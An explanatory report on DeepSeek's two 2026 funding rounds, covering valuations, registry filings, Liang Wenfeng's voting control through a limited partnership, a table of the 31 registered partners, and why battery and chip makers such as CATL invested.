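# Why power, chip, device and platform companies invested in DeepSeek's second funding round of 2026

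## DeepSeek's two funding rounds of 2026 and the terms it set

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded, which trades using computer models. DeepSeek develops large language models, the software behind chatbots, and is best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Two of them, V3 and R1, brought it worldwide attention in early 2025, and a larger one, V4, followed in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside shareholders. High-Flyer paid for the research and chips, which it could afford. DoNews' *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (2026) puts the fund's assets under management at more than 70 billion yuan and its 2025 return at 56.55%.

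DeepSeek raised outside funding twice in 2026. The first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan, and the second in October at a reported 105.5 billion yuan (about 15.8 billion US dollars). The October investors included a battery maker, two state telecom operators, chip companies, makers of phones, cars and kitchen appliances, several internet platforms and many investment funds. DeepSeek offered them very little besides the shares, which makes it harder to explain why companies with so little in common all invested.

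DeepSeek has not disclosed the size or terms of the second round, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) noted on 20 November. Chinese companies must register their owners, so the ownership percentages are public, but the register does not include prices. The prices and most of the terms come from journalists quoting unnamed people close to the deal.

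### The first round

DeepSeek had two reasons to take outside investment. The first was to keep its staff. V4's technical report lists nearly 300 authors, ten of them marked with an asterisk because they had already left, some for large rivals. Those who stayed held share options, but nobody could tell what these were worth until an outside investor put a price on the company. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), a detailed chronology on the business news site Huxiu, adds that DeepSeek set aside a further 5% of the company for staff options alongside the round, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the round's price. Liang reportedly told investors that a stable team was the one interest the company could not compromise on. The second reason was the growing cost of compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run AI models, which was becoming more than High-Flyer could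 pay alone.

Investors signed at the end of May and the round closed on 16 June. According to press accounts, Liang personally invested the most, about 20 billion yuan. Tencent, the internet and games company, put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Six other companies and funds supplied most of the rest, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, added about 1 billion.

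Company records from July fit the reported outside investment well. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) found two new owners in them. Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership that pools the private investors' money, holds 8.52%, and the state fund holds 0.28%. If 31 billion yuan bought the combined 8.80%, the whole company was worth roughly 352 billion yuan, close to the figure of about 350 billion given in the press.

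Liang's 20 billion is harder to trace in the company's filings. A Chinese company files a nominal sum called registered capital, which determines each owner's percentage. DeepSeek's rose from 15 million yuan to 16.45 million in the first round, and the two new owners account for the entire increase. Liang's payment probably corresponds to an earlier filing, dated 27 April. According to DoNews, Liang alone took up 5 million yuan of new registered capital in that filing, going from a direct stake of 1% to one of 34%. Whether or not that filing reflects the payment, about two fifths of the record sum came from the founder, and outsiders ended up with less than 9% of the company.

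### The second round

Talks about raising more money began in mid-July, and reports disagreed from the start about the amount. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, Bloomberg, 2026) gave a target of at least 10 billion yuan, at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan. *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans* (Yang, Liu and Osawa) gave a target of 50 billion yuan for the same month.

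Remarks attributed to Liang about China's dependence on Nvidia's chips and its lag behind the United States spread online after a meeting with investors, though Bloomberg could not verify them. The talks then stopped, and DeepSeek told several prospective investors verbally that they would not be signing in the coming days. Fan and Li's sources said this was partly because the leak had irritated Liang.

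The round resumed in early August, so discreetly that some of the institutions involved in July had not heard of it. *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026), citing the magazine Caijing, reported that the target was now 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion before the new money. At the end of August, people in the deal still gave Caijing the figure of 50 billion and thought the round was nearly finished. But commitments had reached at least 80 billion by 6 October, and a week later the target had doubled to about 100 billion. Bloomberg reported on 22 October that the round was complete, and The Information, an American technology publication, gave the final figure of 105.5 billion on 30 October. On 19 November, the press reported the new owners from company records. The valuation before the new money stayed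 at about 500 billion from August on.

*DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (智东西, 2026) gives two reasons for the doubling, both from The Information's sources. The first is the price of chips. During the four months of the round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to about 19 million, more than five times what a similar server costs in most countries. American export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips both contribute to the high price. The second reason is that DeepSeek wanted a cash reserve in case an AI bubble burst. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two listed Chinese rivals, had fallen a long way, and raising money after a general fall would be much harder.

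The rise in the server price from 15 to 19 million, or 27%, cannot explain much of the doubling by itself. Even if DeepSeek had planned to spend all of the original 50 billion on such servers, it would have needed about 63 billion to buy the same number, which leaves some 42 billion to account for. The rest may be for the reserve, and DeepSeek may also have raised more because the money was on offer. One investor told Caijing that the first round had drawn more than 100 billion yuan of interest, about twice what DeepSeek accepted. A broker quoted in 虎嗅's *DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化* (2026) thought this leftover demand was the main reason for selling more shares at an unchanged price, and added that a larger reserve would spare DeepSeek some later fundraising.

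The filing supports the figure of 105.5 billion. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that registered capital rose in the second round from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707, so the buyers of the new capital own 17.43% of DeepSeek. If they paid 105.5 billion, the whole company is worth 605.4 billion, which almost exactly matches the valuation of 500 billion before the round plus the 105.5 billion raised. The Information published its figure about three weeks before the press reported the filing, so the match is some evidence that the figure is right. It also casts doubt on the post-money valuation (the value of the company with the new money included) of 615.5 billion that most reports repeat, which is 10 billion more than the other two figures imply. Nobody has explained the difference.

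By the same calculation, the first-round investors had a paper gain by October. Outsiders paid about 21,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital in June and about 30,400 in the second round, a rise of 42%.

### Who casts the votes

DeepSeek sold 105.5 billion yuan of shares at that price instead of 50 billion, so the new investors got 17.4% of the company rather than 9.1%. Most founders would lose a lot of influence this way, but Liang lost none because of how the new investors hold their shares.

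The 31 new investors in the records hold their stake in DeepSeek through Hangzhou Chengyan, a limited partnership that owns 17.265% of the company. All 31 are limited partners, so they supply money and share in the gains, while the general partner runs the partnership and votes its shares. The general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company that holds only 0.0001% of Chengyan's capital and is 99% owned by Liang, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang therefore controls how Chengyan votes its DeepSeek shares.

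The disproportion is extreme. Before the round the partners' registered contributions to Chengyan came to 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce had supplied 83.33%, or 5,000 yuan. If Chengce has added nothing since, its share of the enlarged capital does indeed round to 0.0001%, and those 5,000 yuan control the votes on shares for which other people paid more than 100 billion. (The contributions now on file total 3.44 billion yuan, about a thirtieth of the reported price. As with registered capital, the percentages are informative and the amounts are not.)

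The round sold 17.43% of DeepSeek, and Chengyan holds 17.265%. The remaining 0.16% is worth about 1 billion yuan. The state AI fund reportedly invested about 1 billion again and is not among Chengyan's partners, so it very probably bought this stake directly, as it had in June. Tencent holds 9.5653% of Chengyan. If the whole of Chengyan cost 104.5 billion yuan, Tencent's share cost 10.0 billion, which matches the amount reported in the press.

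IT之家 estimates that Liang held about 67.42% of the company after the round, directly and indirectly. This may be a little high, since diluting the 84% reported in April by the two later increases in registered capital leaves about 63%, and the site does not explain its calculation. The difference does not affect Liang's control, because the state AI fund is the only outsider known to have its own votes, and its two purchases together amount to roughly 0.4% of the company.

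### What the investors gave up

The first-round terms are fairly well documented, but only by the press, and 虎嗅's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) warns that nobody had officially confirmed them. Investors put their money into the partnership that Liang manages, received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relies on Reuters' account of a report by The Information. Only the state AI fund invested in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and freedom to sell. The others also had no board seats, according to *DeepSeek的悖论*. 智东西 reports that the five-year restriction would end early if DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange. A commentator in 虎嗅's *起跑线还没过呢，香槟就开了* (2026) still called these tyrant's terms, and thought that big investors had accepted them only because they felt they had to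 take part.

Investors in the second round almost certainly have no voting rights. Company records show the limited partnership and its general partner, and 郑 writes that the new investors cannot vote. The partnership agreement is private, so a particular investor could still have a side promise. The only information on board seats comes from the reports about June.

Accounts conflict on how long second-round investors are barred from selling. In August, *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (邹, 2026) cited participants as saying that the round might bar sales for three years, to suit a planned listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, and that first-round investors were renegotiating their own terms to match. In November, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家* still gave the period as five years, but it based this on the first round's structure.

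Whatever the contracts contain, securities rules require anyone who buys into a company during the twelve months before it applies to list to hold the shares for at least 36 months from the purchase. If DeepSeek applies around the end of 2026, second-round investors cannot sell before the autumn of 2029. The rule would also apply to the first-round investors, who bought in June 2026. 虎嗅's chronology gives 2031 as the earliest those first-round investors can sell, which is correct only if neither the renegotiation nor the early-listing clause shortens the original five-year holding period. Three years is therefore the safer assumption for the second round, as nobody has confirmed that its investors must hold for five.

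At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through a holding structure of this kind, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Other investors who had been interested worked out their likely return after taxes and fees and decided to wait.

### How DeepSeek chose

Investors willing to accept the terms could still be shut out. For the first round, Liang drew up the list of investors personally and approached most of them himself. In those months, one investor reportedly agreed to pay a go-between 5 million yuan for a meeting with Liang, travelled to Hangzhou three times without getting one, and asked for the money back. A state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest reportedly got no further than a general company email address.

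People in the deal told 邹 in August that Liang favoured industrial investors in the second round, meaning companies that mainly make or sell something and might be useful to DeepSeek. One manager of state money who asked for an allocation was told to write a paragraph on what the institution could do for DeepSeek. By September, according to 钛媒体, this request had become a set of conditions: a background in industry and in listed companies, at least 100 million yuan from each backer of a participating fund, and a written statement of the data and business cooperation on offer.

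These conditions were looser than they sound. According to the article, a fund run by Hengdian, a conglomerate from Zhejiang province, met all of them, yet the article's list of the fund's backers shows that nine contributed less than 100 million yuan each, one of them only 11 million. Industrial usefulness was also only a preference, since Chengyan's partners include brokers, an insurer and venture capital firms.

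DeepSeek appears to have been strict about where the money came from. Investors who approached through a fund or a special-purpose vehicle had to reveal the people and companies behind it at every layer. One of them told 虎嗅 that the money was turned away without any reason and that no other deal had involved such a check. 杨 describes a backer whom several fund managers were courting, and who dropped out because the name did not pass DeepSeek's review. Some fund managers had to return money they had already collected for the round. Even some industrial companies that DeepSeek was happy to have did not get a direct place in Chengyan and had to back an investment fund that had one.

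A person close to the deal told 杨 that first-round investors had priority, and the register supports this. Of the eight outside investors in the first-round partnership, all but the online retailer JD.com are also in Chengyan, and those seven together hold 38.7% of it.

The investors had little information on which to base a decision. 钛媒体 writes that there was no report from due diligence, the review of a company's books and legal affairs that normally precedes a purchase of this size, and participants told 杨 that they had received few documents. Several asked for better terms through their fund managers and were nearly always told that there was nothing to negotiate.

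The register contradicts the rumour that Liang set a minimum of 5 billion yuan for anyone investing directly, at least in the form in which it circulated. 虎嗅's chronology repeats the rumour and says that Shixi Capital, a semiconductor investor connected with the memory-chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming, was planning to invest that amount. *朱一明做VC，给DeepSeek准备了50亿* (2026), published by 投中网 in September, has the same figure in its headline. The Chengyan partnership totals 104.5 billion yuan, so 5 billion corresponds to a stake of 4.78%. Only six of its 29 investors reach that level, counting CATL's three funds as one. The carmaker Geely and the social platform Xiaohongshu have about 1 billion each, and the smallest stake, held by an arm of the investment bank CICC, is worth half a billion. "Directly" may have meant buying shares in DeepSeek itself, but the only investor known to have done that is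 the state AI fund, which put in 1 billion.

Still, the rumour may have had some basis. Subtracting the other thirty partners' stakes leaves 3.35% for Shixi, or 3.5 billion yuan, well short of the 5 billion it was said to have ready. GigaDevice, the chip company that helped set Shixi up, holds a separate 1.4348%, or 1.5 billion, and in August 邹 had reported that GigaDevice would take about 1.5 billion of Shixi's 5 billion. Together the two stakes come to 5.0 billion. An affiliate of the insurer China Life also holds exactly 5.0 billion. So 5 billion could have been the size of an allocation that DeepSeek was offering in the summer, which related investors could divide between them, though it clearly did not limit Geely.

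## The 31 registered partners and what each put in

The calculation used to price the stakes of Shixi and GigaDevice works for every partner in Chengyan. Company records give each partner's percentage, and the press has reported that Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653%. If every partner paid the same price for each 1%, that price was about 1.05 billion yuan, and Chengyan took in 10 ÷ 0.095653, or about 104.5 billion yuan. Chengyan owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's new stake in DeepSeek is 9.5653% of 17.265%, or about 1.65%.

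The percentages of Chengyan in the table come from 杨's account of the records, and the same figures appear in 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from them. Both articles give Shixi's stake only as more than 3.3%, so the table's 3.35% is what remains after subtracting the other partners' stakes from 100%.

| Company behind the partner | Registered partner | % of Chengyan | Estimated sum (billion yuan) | % of DeepSeek |
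|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Power* | *3 partners* | *9.57* | *10.00* | *1.65* |
| CATL (batteries) | Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan | 4.9198 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| CATL | Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan | 4.4410 | 4.64 | 0.77 |
| CATL | Fujian Shidai Zeyuan | 0.2045 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| *Chips* | *3 partners* | *6.38* | *6.67* | *1.10* |
| Shixi Capital (chip investor) | Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 | about 3.35 | 3.50 | 0.58 |
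| Juyuan (chip investor linked to SMIC) | Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui | 1.5974 | 1.67 | 0.28 |
| GigaDevice (memory chips) | GigaDevice | 1.4348 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| *Telecoms* | *2 partners* | *10.52* | *11.00* | *1.82* |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Investment Holdings | 7.6522 | 8.00 | 1.32 |
| China Telecom | China Telecom | 2.8696 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| *Devices and manufacturing* | *4 partners* | *9.47* | *9.90* | *1.63* |
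| vivo (phones) | Vivo Mobile Communication | 2.8696 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Midea (home appliances) | Midea Investment | 2.8696 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Luxshare (electronics) | Lizhen Precision (Kunshan) | 2.7739 | 2.90 | 0.48 |
| Geely (cars) | Zhejiang Geely Industrial Investment | 0.9565 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| *Platforms* | *5 partners* | *17.22* | *18.00* | *2.97* |
| Tencent (internet and games) | Shanghai Hengxiu | 9.5653 | 10.00 | 1.65 |
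| Meituan (food delivery) | Meituan Longzhu | 2.8696 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| NetEase (games) | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | 2.3913 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| Ctrip (travel booking) | Shanghai Kehui | 1.4348 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Xiaohongshu (social platform) | Xingyin (Shanghai) | 0.9565 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| *Financial investors* | *14 partners* | *46.85* | *48.97* | *8.09* |
| CITIC Securities (broker) | CITIC Securities Investment | 7.6522 | 8.00 | 1.32 |
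| Monolith | Tianjin Lisi Xingshen | 7.1740 | 7.50 | 1.24 |
| China Life (insurer) | Qingdao Chengxin Zhida | 4.7826 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| CPE Yuanfeng | Hangzhou Yuanfeng Panrui | 3.3479 | 3.50 | 0.58 |
| Loyal Valley Capital | Ningbo Zhixing Yueheng | 3.3479 | 3.50 | 0.58 |
| Boyu Capital | Boyu Xiaohe | 3.3479 | 3.50 | 0.58 |
| Shixiang Capital | Shixiang Shangshi (Tianjin) | 3.3479 | 3.50 | 0.58 |
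| IDG Capital | Tianjin Yuncheng | 3.3236 | 3.47 | 0.57 |
| Gaorong Capital | Tianjin Gaorong Changying | 2.8696 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Legend Capital | Hangzhou Junlian Jiatu | 2.8696 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Hengdian Capital | Hengdian Baihui | 1.4348 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Hongzhuo Capital | Jiaxing Hongzhuo Keqing | 1.4348 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| CICC (investment bank) | CICC Hegang (Hebei) fund | 1.4348 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
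| CICC | CICC Pucheng | 0.4783 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| *All 31* | | *100* | *104.54* | *17.27* |

### How far to trust the sums

Every estimate depends on Tencent's 10 billion yuan, so an error in that figure would affect them all. The other amounts suggest it is correct. Counting CATL's three funds as one investor, 27 of the 29 amounts are multiples of 100 million yuan. The exceptions are IDG's 3.47 billion and Juyuan's 1.67 billion. Investors tend to commit round amounts, and even a small error in Tencent's figure would have made the estimates less round. If Tencent had paid 10.3 billion, for example, China Mobile would have paid 8.24 billion and vivo 3.09 billion.

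The press had reported some of the sums before the records came out. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which summarises The Information's article of 30 October, gives 3.5 billion for Boyu and 10 billion for CATL. It puts vivo, Meituan, Midea, Luxshare, Geely, Ctrip and Xiaohongshu at between 1 and 3 billion each, and the two telecom operators, CITIC Securities, CICC and China Life at between 2 and 8 billion each. These figures fit the table, although CICC reaches 2 billion only with its two partners combined.

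The sizes of two funds also fit. Monolith's fund has registered capital of 7.52 billion yuan, just above the 7.50 billion that its stake should have cost. Hengdian's fund raised 1.65 billion, and 钛媒体 reports that it took about 1.5 billion of the round.

The state AI fund very probably bought the small stake outside Chengyan, and the same price fits that stake. Subtracting 智东西's figure for Chengyan's part of the new registered capital leaves 32,237 yuan, which would have cost 980 million yuan at that price. The fund invested the same amount in June, according to 郑, and 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) includes it among the second-round investors. Adding the 980 million to Chengyan's 104.54 billion gives the reported total of 105.5 billion.

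The contributions on file for Chengyan total 3.44 billion yuan. They equal 1,000 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital that Chengyan holds, plus 5,000 yuan, so the total comes from a simple formula rather than a price. Liang's company, the general partner, had paid in 5,000 yuan before the round, so it seems to have added nothing since.

### The missing 10 billion in the valuation

Chengyan's figures and DeepSeek's registered capital both imply a valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan after the round, while most reports give 615.5 billion.

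A valuation of 510 billion before the round, instead of 500 billion, would produce the higher press figure. But then every share would have cost 2% more, and Tencent would have paid 10.2 billion for its stake. The press figure could also include shares that DeepSeek has yet to register. Those shares would have to be worth 10 billion, but the only known candidate, the 5% that DeepSeek set aside for staff options in June, would be worth about 25 billion at the October price.

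A copying error seems more likely. The two figures differ by a single digit, and later reports appear to have taken the number from The Information or from each other. Press valuations of DeepSeek have been unreliable before. 钛媒体 gives 400 billion for the first round, but the filings imply about 352 billion. If it is an error, it changes the valuation by less than 2% and does not change any partner's percentage.

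### Industrial and financial money

Industrial investors supplied about 55.6 billion yuan, or 53% of Chengyan, and financial investors supplied about 49.0 billion. Press reports class about 27% of the round as state money, which came from both kinds of investor. Platforms were the largest industrial group, with 18 billion yuan, or 17%, but Tencent alone invested 10 billion of this. The other four platforms together invested 8 billion, less than the telecom operators, CATL or the device makers.

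China Mobile supplied an even larger share of the telecom operators' money, 8 billion of the 11 billion. The device makers put in about 3 billion each, except Geely, which put in 1 billion. Chip investors put in the least, 6.7 billion in total, with more than three quarters of it coming through investment funds.

Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, CITIC Securities and Monolith were the five largest investors and put in 43.5 billion yuan between them. Geely and Xiaohongshu, at the other end, each paid 1 billion yuan for about a sixth of one per cent of DeepSeek. A stake of that size would give them little control even if it carried votes.

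Industrial companies also supplied about half or more of the outside money in the first round, in June. Tencent and CATL invested 15 billion of the roughly 31 billion yuan, or 48%, before counting NetEase and JD.com. 东方财富网 contrasts the second round's mix with the first round, which it describes as mainly financial, but the reported sums do not support that contrast. The range of businesses widened in October. The industrial investors in June were three internet companies and a battery maker, while every chip, telecom, phone, appliance and car company on the list first invested in October. An explanation of the second round has to cover these newcomers as well as Tencent and CATL.

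### Fewer companies than partners, and fewer newcomers

The 31 investors cited in headlines are legal entities. CATL accounts for three of them and CICC for two, which leaves 28 separate names. The state AI fund, which invested directly, brings the total to 29, probably what The Information meant by nearly 30 investors. GigaDevice and Shixi are so closely connected that they could also be counted as one.

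Some entities also hold more than one party's money. 金融界 attributes CATL's 10 billion jointly to the company and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, without saying how they divided it. The three CATL funds hold uneven amounts that total exactly 10 billion, which suggests that a single allocation was split afterwards. CATL itself may therefore have spent well below 10 billion.

Some of the 31 partners had already invested in DeepSeek. The seven returning from June are Tencent, CATL, NetEase, Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang, which together put about 40.5 billion yuan into the second round. Including the state AI fund, returning investors put in about 41.5 billion, or 39% of the round. That is about a third more than all outside investors paid in June. Tencent invested the same amount as in June, and CATL invested twice as much. IDG's reported total for both rounds is 6.5 billion, so it must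 have put in about 3 billion in June and slightly more in October.

Tencent's two purchases add up to about 4.0% of DeepSeek, and CATL's to about 2.8%, assuming both paid the standard June price. These are the largest known outside holdings. Investors who first invested in October supplied about 64 billion yuan, of which 33 billion came from industrial companies and 31 billion from financial ones.

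### How CXMT and SMIC are connected

金融界 lists two more chip companies among the investors, CXMT and SMIC, but neither is a partner in Chengyan. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in servers and phones. SMIC is a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies.

SMIC is connected through Juyuan, an investment firm it backs, according to 投中网. One of Juyuan's funds holds a 1.5974% stake in Chengyan, worth 1.67 billion yuan, but it is not known how much of that money came from SMIC. Because the amount isn't round, it looks more like whatever the fund had managed to raise than one company's agreed allocation, so the records don't establish that SMIC is an investor in DeepSeek.

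CXMT is connected through its founder and chairman, Zhu Yiming, who also founded and chairs GigaDevice. The two are separate listed companies, and Zhu owns only 2.38% of CXMT and 5.13% of GigaDevice, according to 凤凰网科技's *朱一明左手长鑫涨疯，右手兆易创新跌停* (2026). The 1.5 billion yuan that GigaDevice invested in its own name therefore came from a company with its own shareholders. GigaDevice could easily afford the investment, as it had about 18.9 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, according to 21世纪商业评论's *朱一明，投了梁文锋* (2026).

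Any money from CXMT is more likely to be in the 3.5 billion that came through Shixi Capital. GigaDevice and an investment team set Shixi up in 2015, and the name of Shixi's fund in Chengyan, Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1, includes GigaDevice's Chinese name, Zhaoyi. GigaDevice is also the largest backer of two other Shixi funds, with 300 million yuan in one and 400 million in the other. But GigaDevice does not own the management firm. 投中网 lists the firm's owners as Zhu Zheng, with 46.15%, and two partnerships.

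Who directed the investment matters more here than who owns the management firm. Two investors close to Shixi told 邹 in August that Zhu Yiming was in overall charge of its DeepSeek deal. The 5 billion planned for that deal matches the combined stakes of Shixi and GigaDevice.

杨 and 智东西 trace the Shixi stake to the fund and its link with GigaDevice, but they do not list the fund's backers. The 3.5 billion could have come from CXMT, from Zhu personally or from other investors. Zhu, CXMT's chairman, had enough wealth to provide it, with shares in the company worth about 87 billion yuan at the midday price on its first day of trading in July.

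CXMT also has its own investment arms, which 21世纪商业评论 says it uses to support its equipment and materials suppliers. None of them is a partner in Chengyan. CXMT founded the newest only in November, with registered capital of 900 million yuan. If CXMT did invest, it probably went through Shixi, in which case it put in at most 3.5 billion yuan.

In August, Zou named five newcomers in talks with DeepSeek: Shixi, Juyuan, Boyu, CPE Yuanfeng and a state investment platform from Hefei, the city where Zhu set up CXMT. The first four are all in Chengyan. The Hefei platform, another possible investor from CXMT's circle, is not listed. It either dropped out or put its money into another investor's fund.

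### Other investors behind the funds

DeepSeek directed some industrial companies to invest through a fund rather than directly, so part of the money in the table's financial group comes from industry.

The largest example is Monolith, an investment firm founded by Cao Xi. 杨 counts 13 listed companies among the backers of Monolith's 7.5 billion yuan fund, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the video platform Bilibili, the games company Perfect World, the drinks chain Mixue and Zijin Mining. The AI chip designer MetaX is another, so the chip industry's interest in the round extends somewhat beyond the three partners in the table.

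These companies' indirect stakes are smaller than their announcements may suggest. Zhihu told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 November that it had invested in DeepSeek through the fund. 大河财立方's *知乎间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) reports the resulting stake as a low single-digit percentage, but the fund holds 1.24% of DeepSeek and has other backers, so Zhihu's indirect stake must be below 1.24%.

The backers of Hengdian's fund are the best documented. 钛媒体 lists 16 partners, the smallest being Hengdian Capital, which manages the fund. Transfar, a chemicals and logistics group, is the largest, with 330 million yuan, or 20% of the fund. The chemicals maker Xin'an and the clothing company Youngor put in 220 million each, and the kitchen appliance maker Robam put in 110 million. Hengdian's own companies supplied about a third. Robam's 6.67% of the fund corresponds to about 0.017% of DeepSeek, or roughly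 100 million yuan at the price of the round.

The way Hengdian set up the fund may keep these backers out of the shareholder count when DeepSeek applies to list. According to 钛媒体, regulators count everyone behind a fund if it was created only to invest in the company that is listing. A registered fund with a wider purpose usually counts as one shareholder. Hengdian registered its fund for high-growth technology companies in general, so it could count as one shareholder if regulators accept that description.

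Less is known about who backs the remaining financial funds. 金融界 mentions that the computer maker Lenovo supports Legend Capital, but this does not show that Lenovo's money went into this fund.

The industrial majority of 53% therefore depends on how one classifies the funds. Counting Hengdian's and Monolith's funds as industrial would raise the share to 62%, though that figure is too high if Monolith's fund also has purely financial backers. Counting Shixi and Juyuan as financial investors, which their legal form would justify, would instead lower it to 48%.

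## The view that power and chip companies are buying future demand

CATL's three funds put about 10 billion yuan into Chengyan and the chip investors about 6.7 billion, together 16% of the partnership. Much of the Chinese business press says both groups were buying a share in a future customer, because they expect to sell the equipment that AI runs on.

1. The growth of AI will raise demand for electrical equipment and for memory chips.
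2. DeepSeek will buy a lot of both, or its choices will influence what other companies buy.
3. A shareholder gets closer to those choices than an ordinary supplier does. It learns earlier what DeepSeek needs and has a better chance of winning the order.
4. A stake in DeepSeek is therefore worth more to a supplier than to a fund, which earns only the return on the shares.

The conclusion holds only for sales that would not have happened without the stake. If DeepSeek would have bought the same batteries from CATL anyway, the shares are worth no more to CATL than to a purely financial investor, such as an insurance company.

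Forecasters broadly agree that AI will need much more electricity. *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单* (象先志, 2026), a column about CATL's first investment in DeepSeek, cites two investment banks. Goldman Sachs expects the world's data centres to use 220% more electricity in 2030 than in 2023, an extra 905 terawatt-hours a year. Morgan Stanley expects demand from Asian data centres to grow by about 24% a year over the same period, reaching about four and a half times its 2023 level.

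The column also gives a reason for CATL to choose DeepSeek over another AI company. Rivals such as Zhipu and MiniMax mostly rent their compute, so the cloud company they rent from has to secure the electricity. High-Flyer built its own computing clusters, spending 200 million yuan on the first in 2019 and 1 billion on the second in 2021, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A company that runs its own data centres has to find power for them, so it has some use for an energy partner.

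### What batteries do in a data centre

Batteries can smooth sudden changes in a data centre's load, keep it running through a power cut, and store wind and solar power for later. These jobs need very different amounts of storage, which matters to a company that sells batteries by the kilowatt-hour.

The sudden changes come from training. Thousands of processors work in step, drawing full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange data or save a copy of the model. According to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026), the dips typically last a few milliseconds. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage for smoothing these changes, concludes that some form of smoothing is essential to make the load predictable and protect the quality of the grid's power.

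*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) describes a device that buffers these fluctuations inside the server rack. It detects a change in load and uses stored energy to make up the difference, giving the grid time to adjust. The prototype handles up to 10 kilowatts, its parts cost $3,500, and it requires no changes to the training software.

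Smoothing takes very little storage, however. Covering a swing of 10 kilowatts for a minute takes about 170 watt-hours, and an electric car's battery holds several hundred times that. Capacitors can also do the same work as batteries, software can spread the calculations more evenly, and firmware on the chips can limit how fast their power use rises and falls.

Data centres already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies, which take over when the grid fails but usually last only minutes. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) argues that these batteries are unsuitable for constantly smoothing AI loads or for long disturbances, and that larger, dedicated battery installations would do better, although controlling them well enough is still an open problem. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), however, cites a study in which the existing backup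 system smoothed an AI load cheaply. If that works in general, data centres have less reason to buy dedicated batteries.

Data centres need the most battery storage when they run on wind and solar power. A 100-megawatt data centre running on solar power would need 1,200 megawatt-hours of storage to get through a twelve-hour night. CATL's sales from this demand depend on how many data centres connect directly to wind and solar farms, since those that rely on the grid can leave most of the balancing of supply and demand to the grid operator.

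### Direct-current supply

CATL has also invested in the equipment that carries power from the grid to the servers. The grid delivers alternating current, but chips and batteries run on direct current. In a conventional data centre, the backup system converts the grid's power to direct current for its batteries and then back to alternating current for the building, and the servers' power supplies convert it to direct current again. *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center* (2026) points out that the losses from each conversion compound. If each stage passes on 97% of the power, 88.5% reaches the chips after four stages, compared with 94.1% after two.

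High-voltage direct-current supply, which runs at hundreds of volts, removes some of the stages by converting the power to direct current early and sending it through the building in that form. Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so a rack that uses 1 megawatt needs about 20,800 amperes at 48 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a given cable rises with the square of the current, so it would be nearly 280 times lower at 800 volts.

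*梁文锋雪中送炭曾毓群* (字母榜, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others have published a specification for 800-volt supply. Most data centres still distribute alternating current, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026), so much of the change to direct current has yet to happen. Batteries fit more easily into a direct-current system, and a battery maker that is also involved in the power supply can design and sell the two together.

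### CATL's other purchases in 2026

CATL has said little about its reasons. In July, an investor asked on a conference call why the company was going into AI data centres. According to CATL's *2026年7月24日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), the official record of the call, managers replied that the future potential was huge and that CATL could offer data centres "a complete set of innovative energy solutions". They added that the business was part of the company's zero-carbon strategy, but gave no sales target and did not mention DeepSeek.

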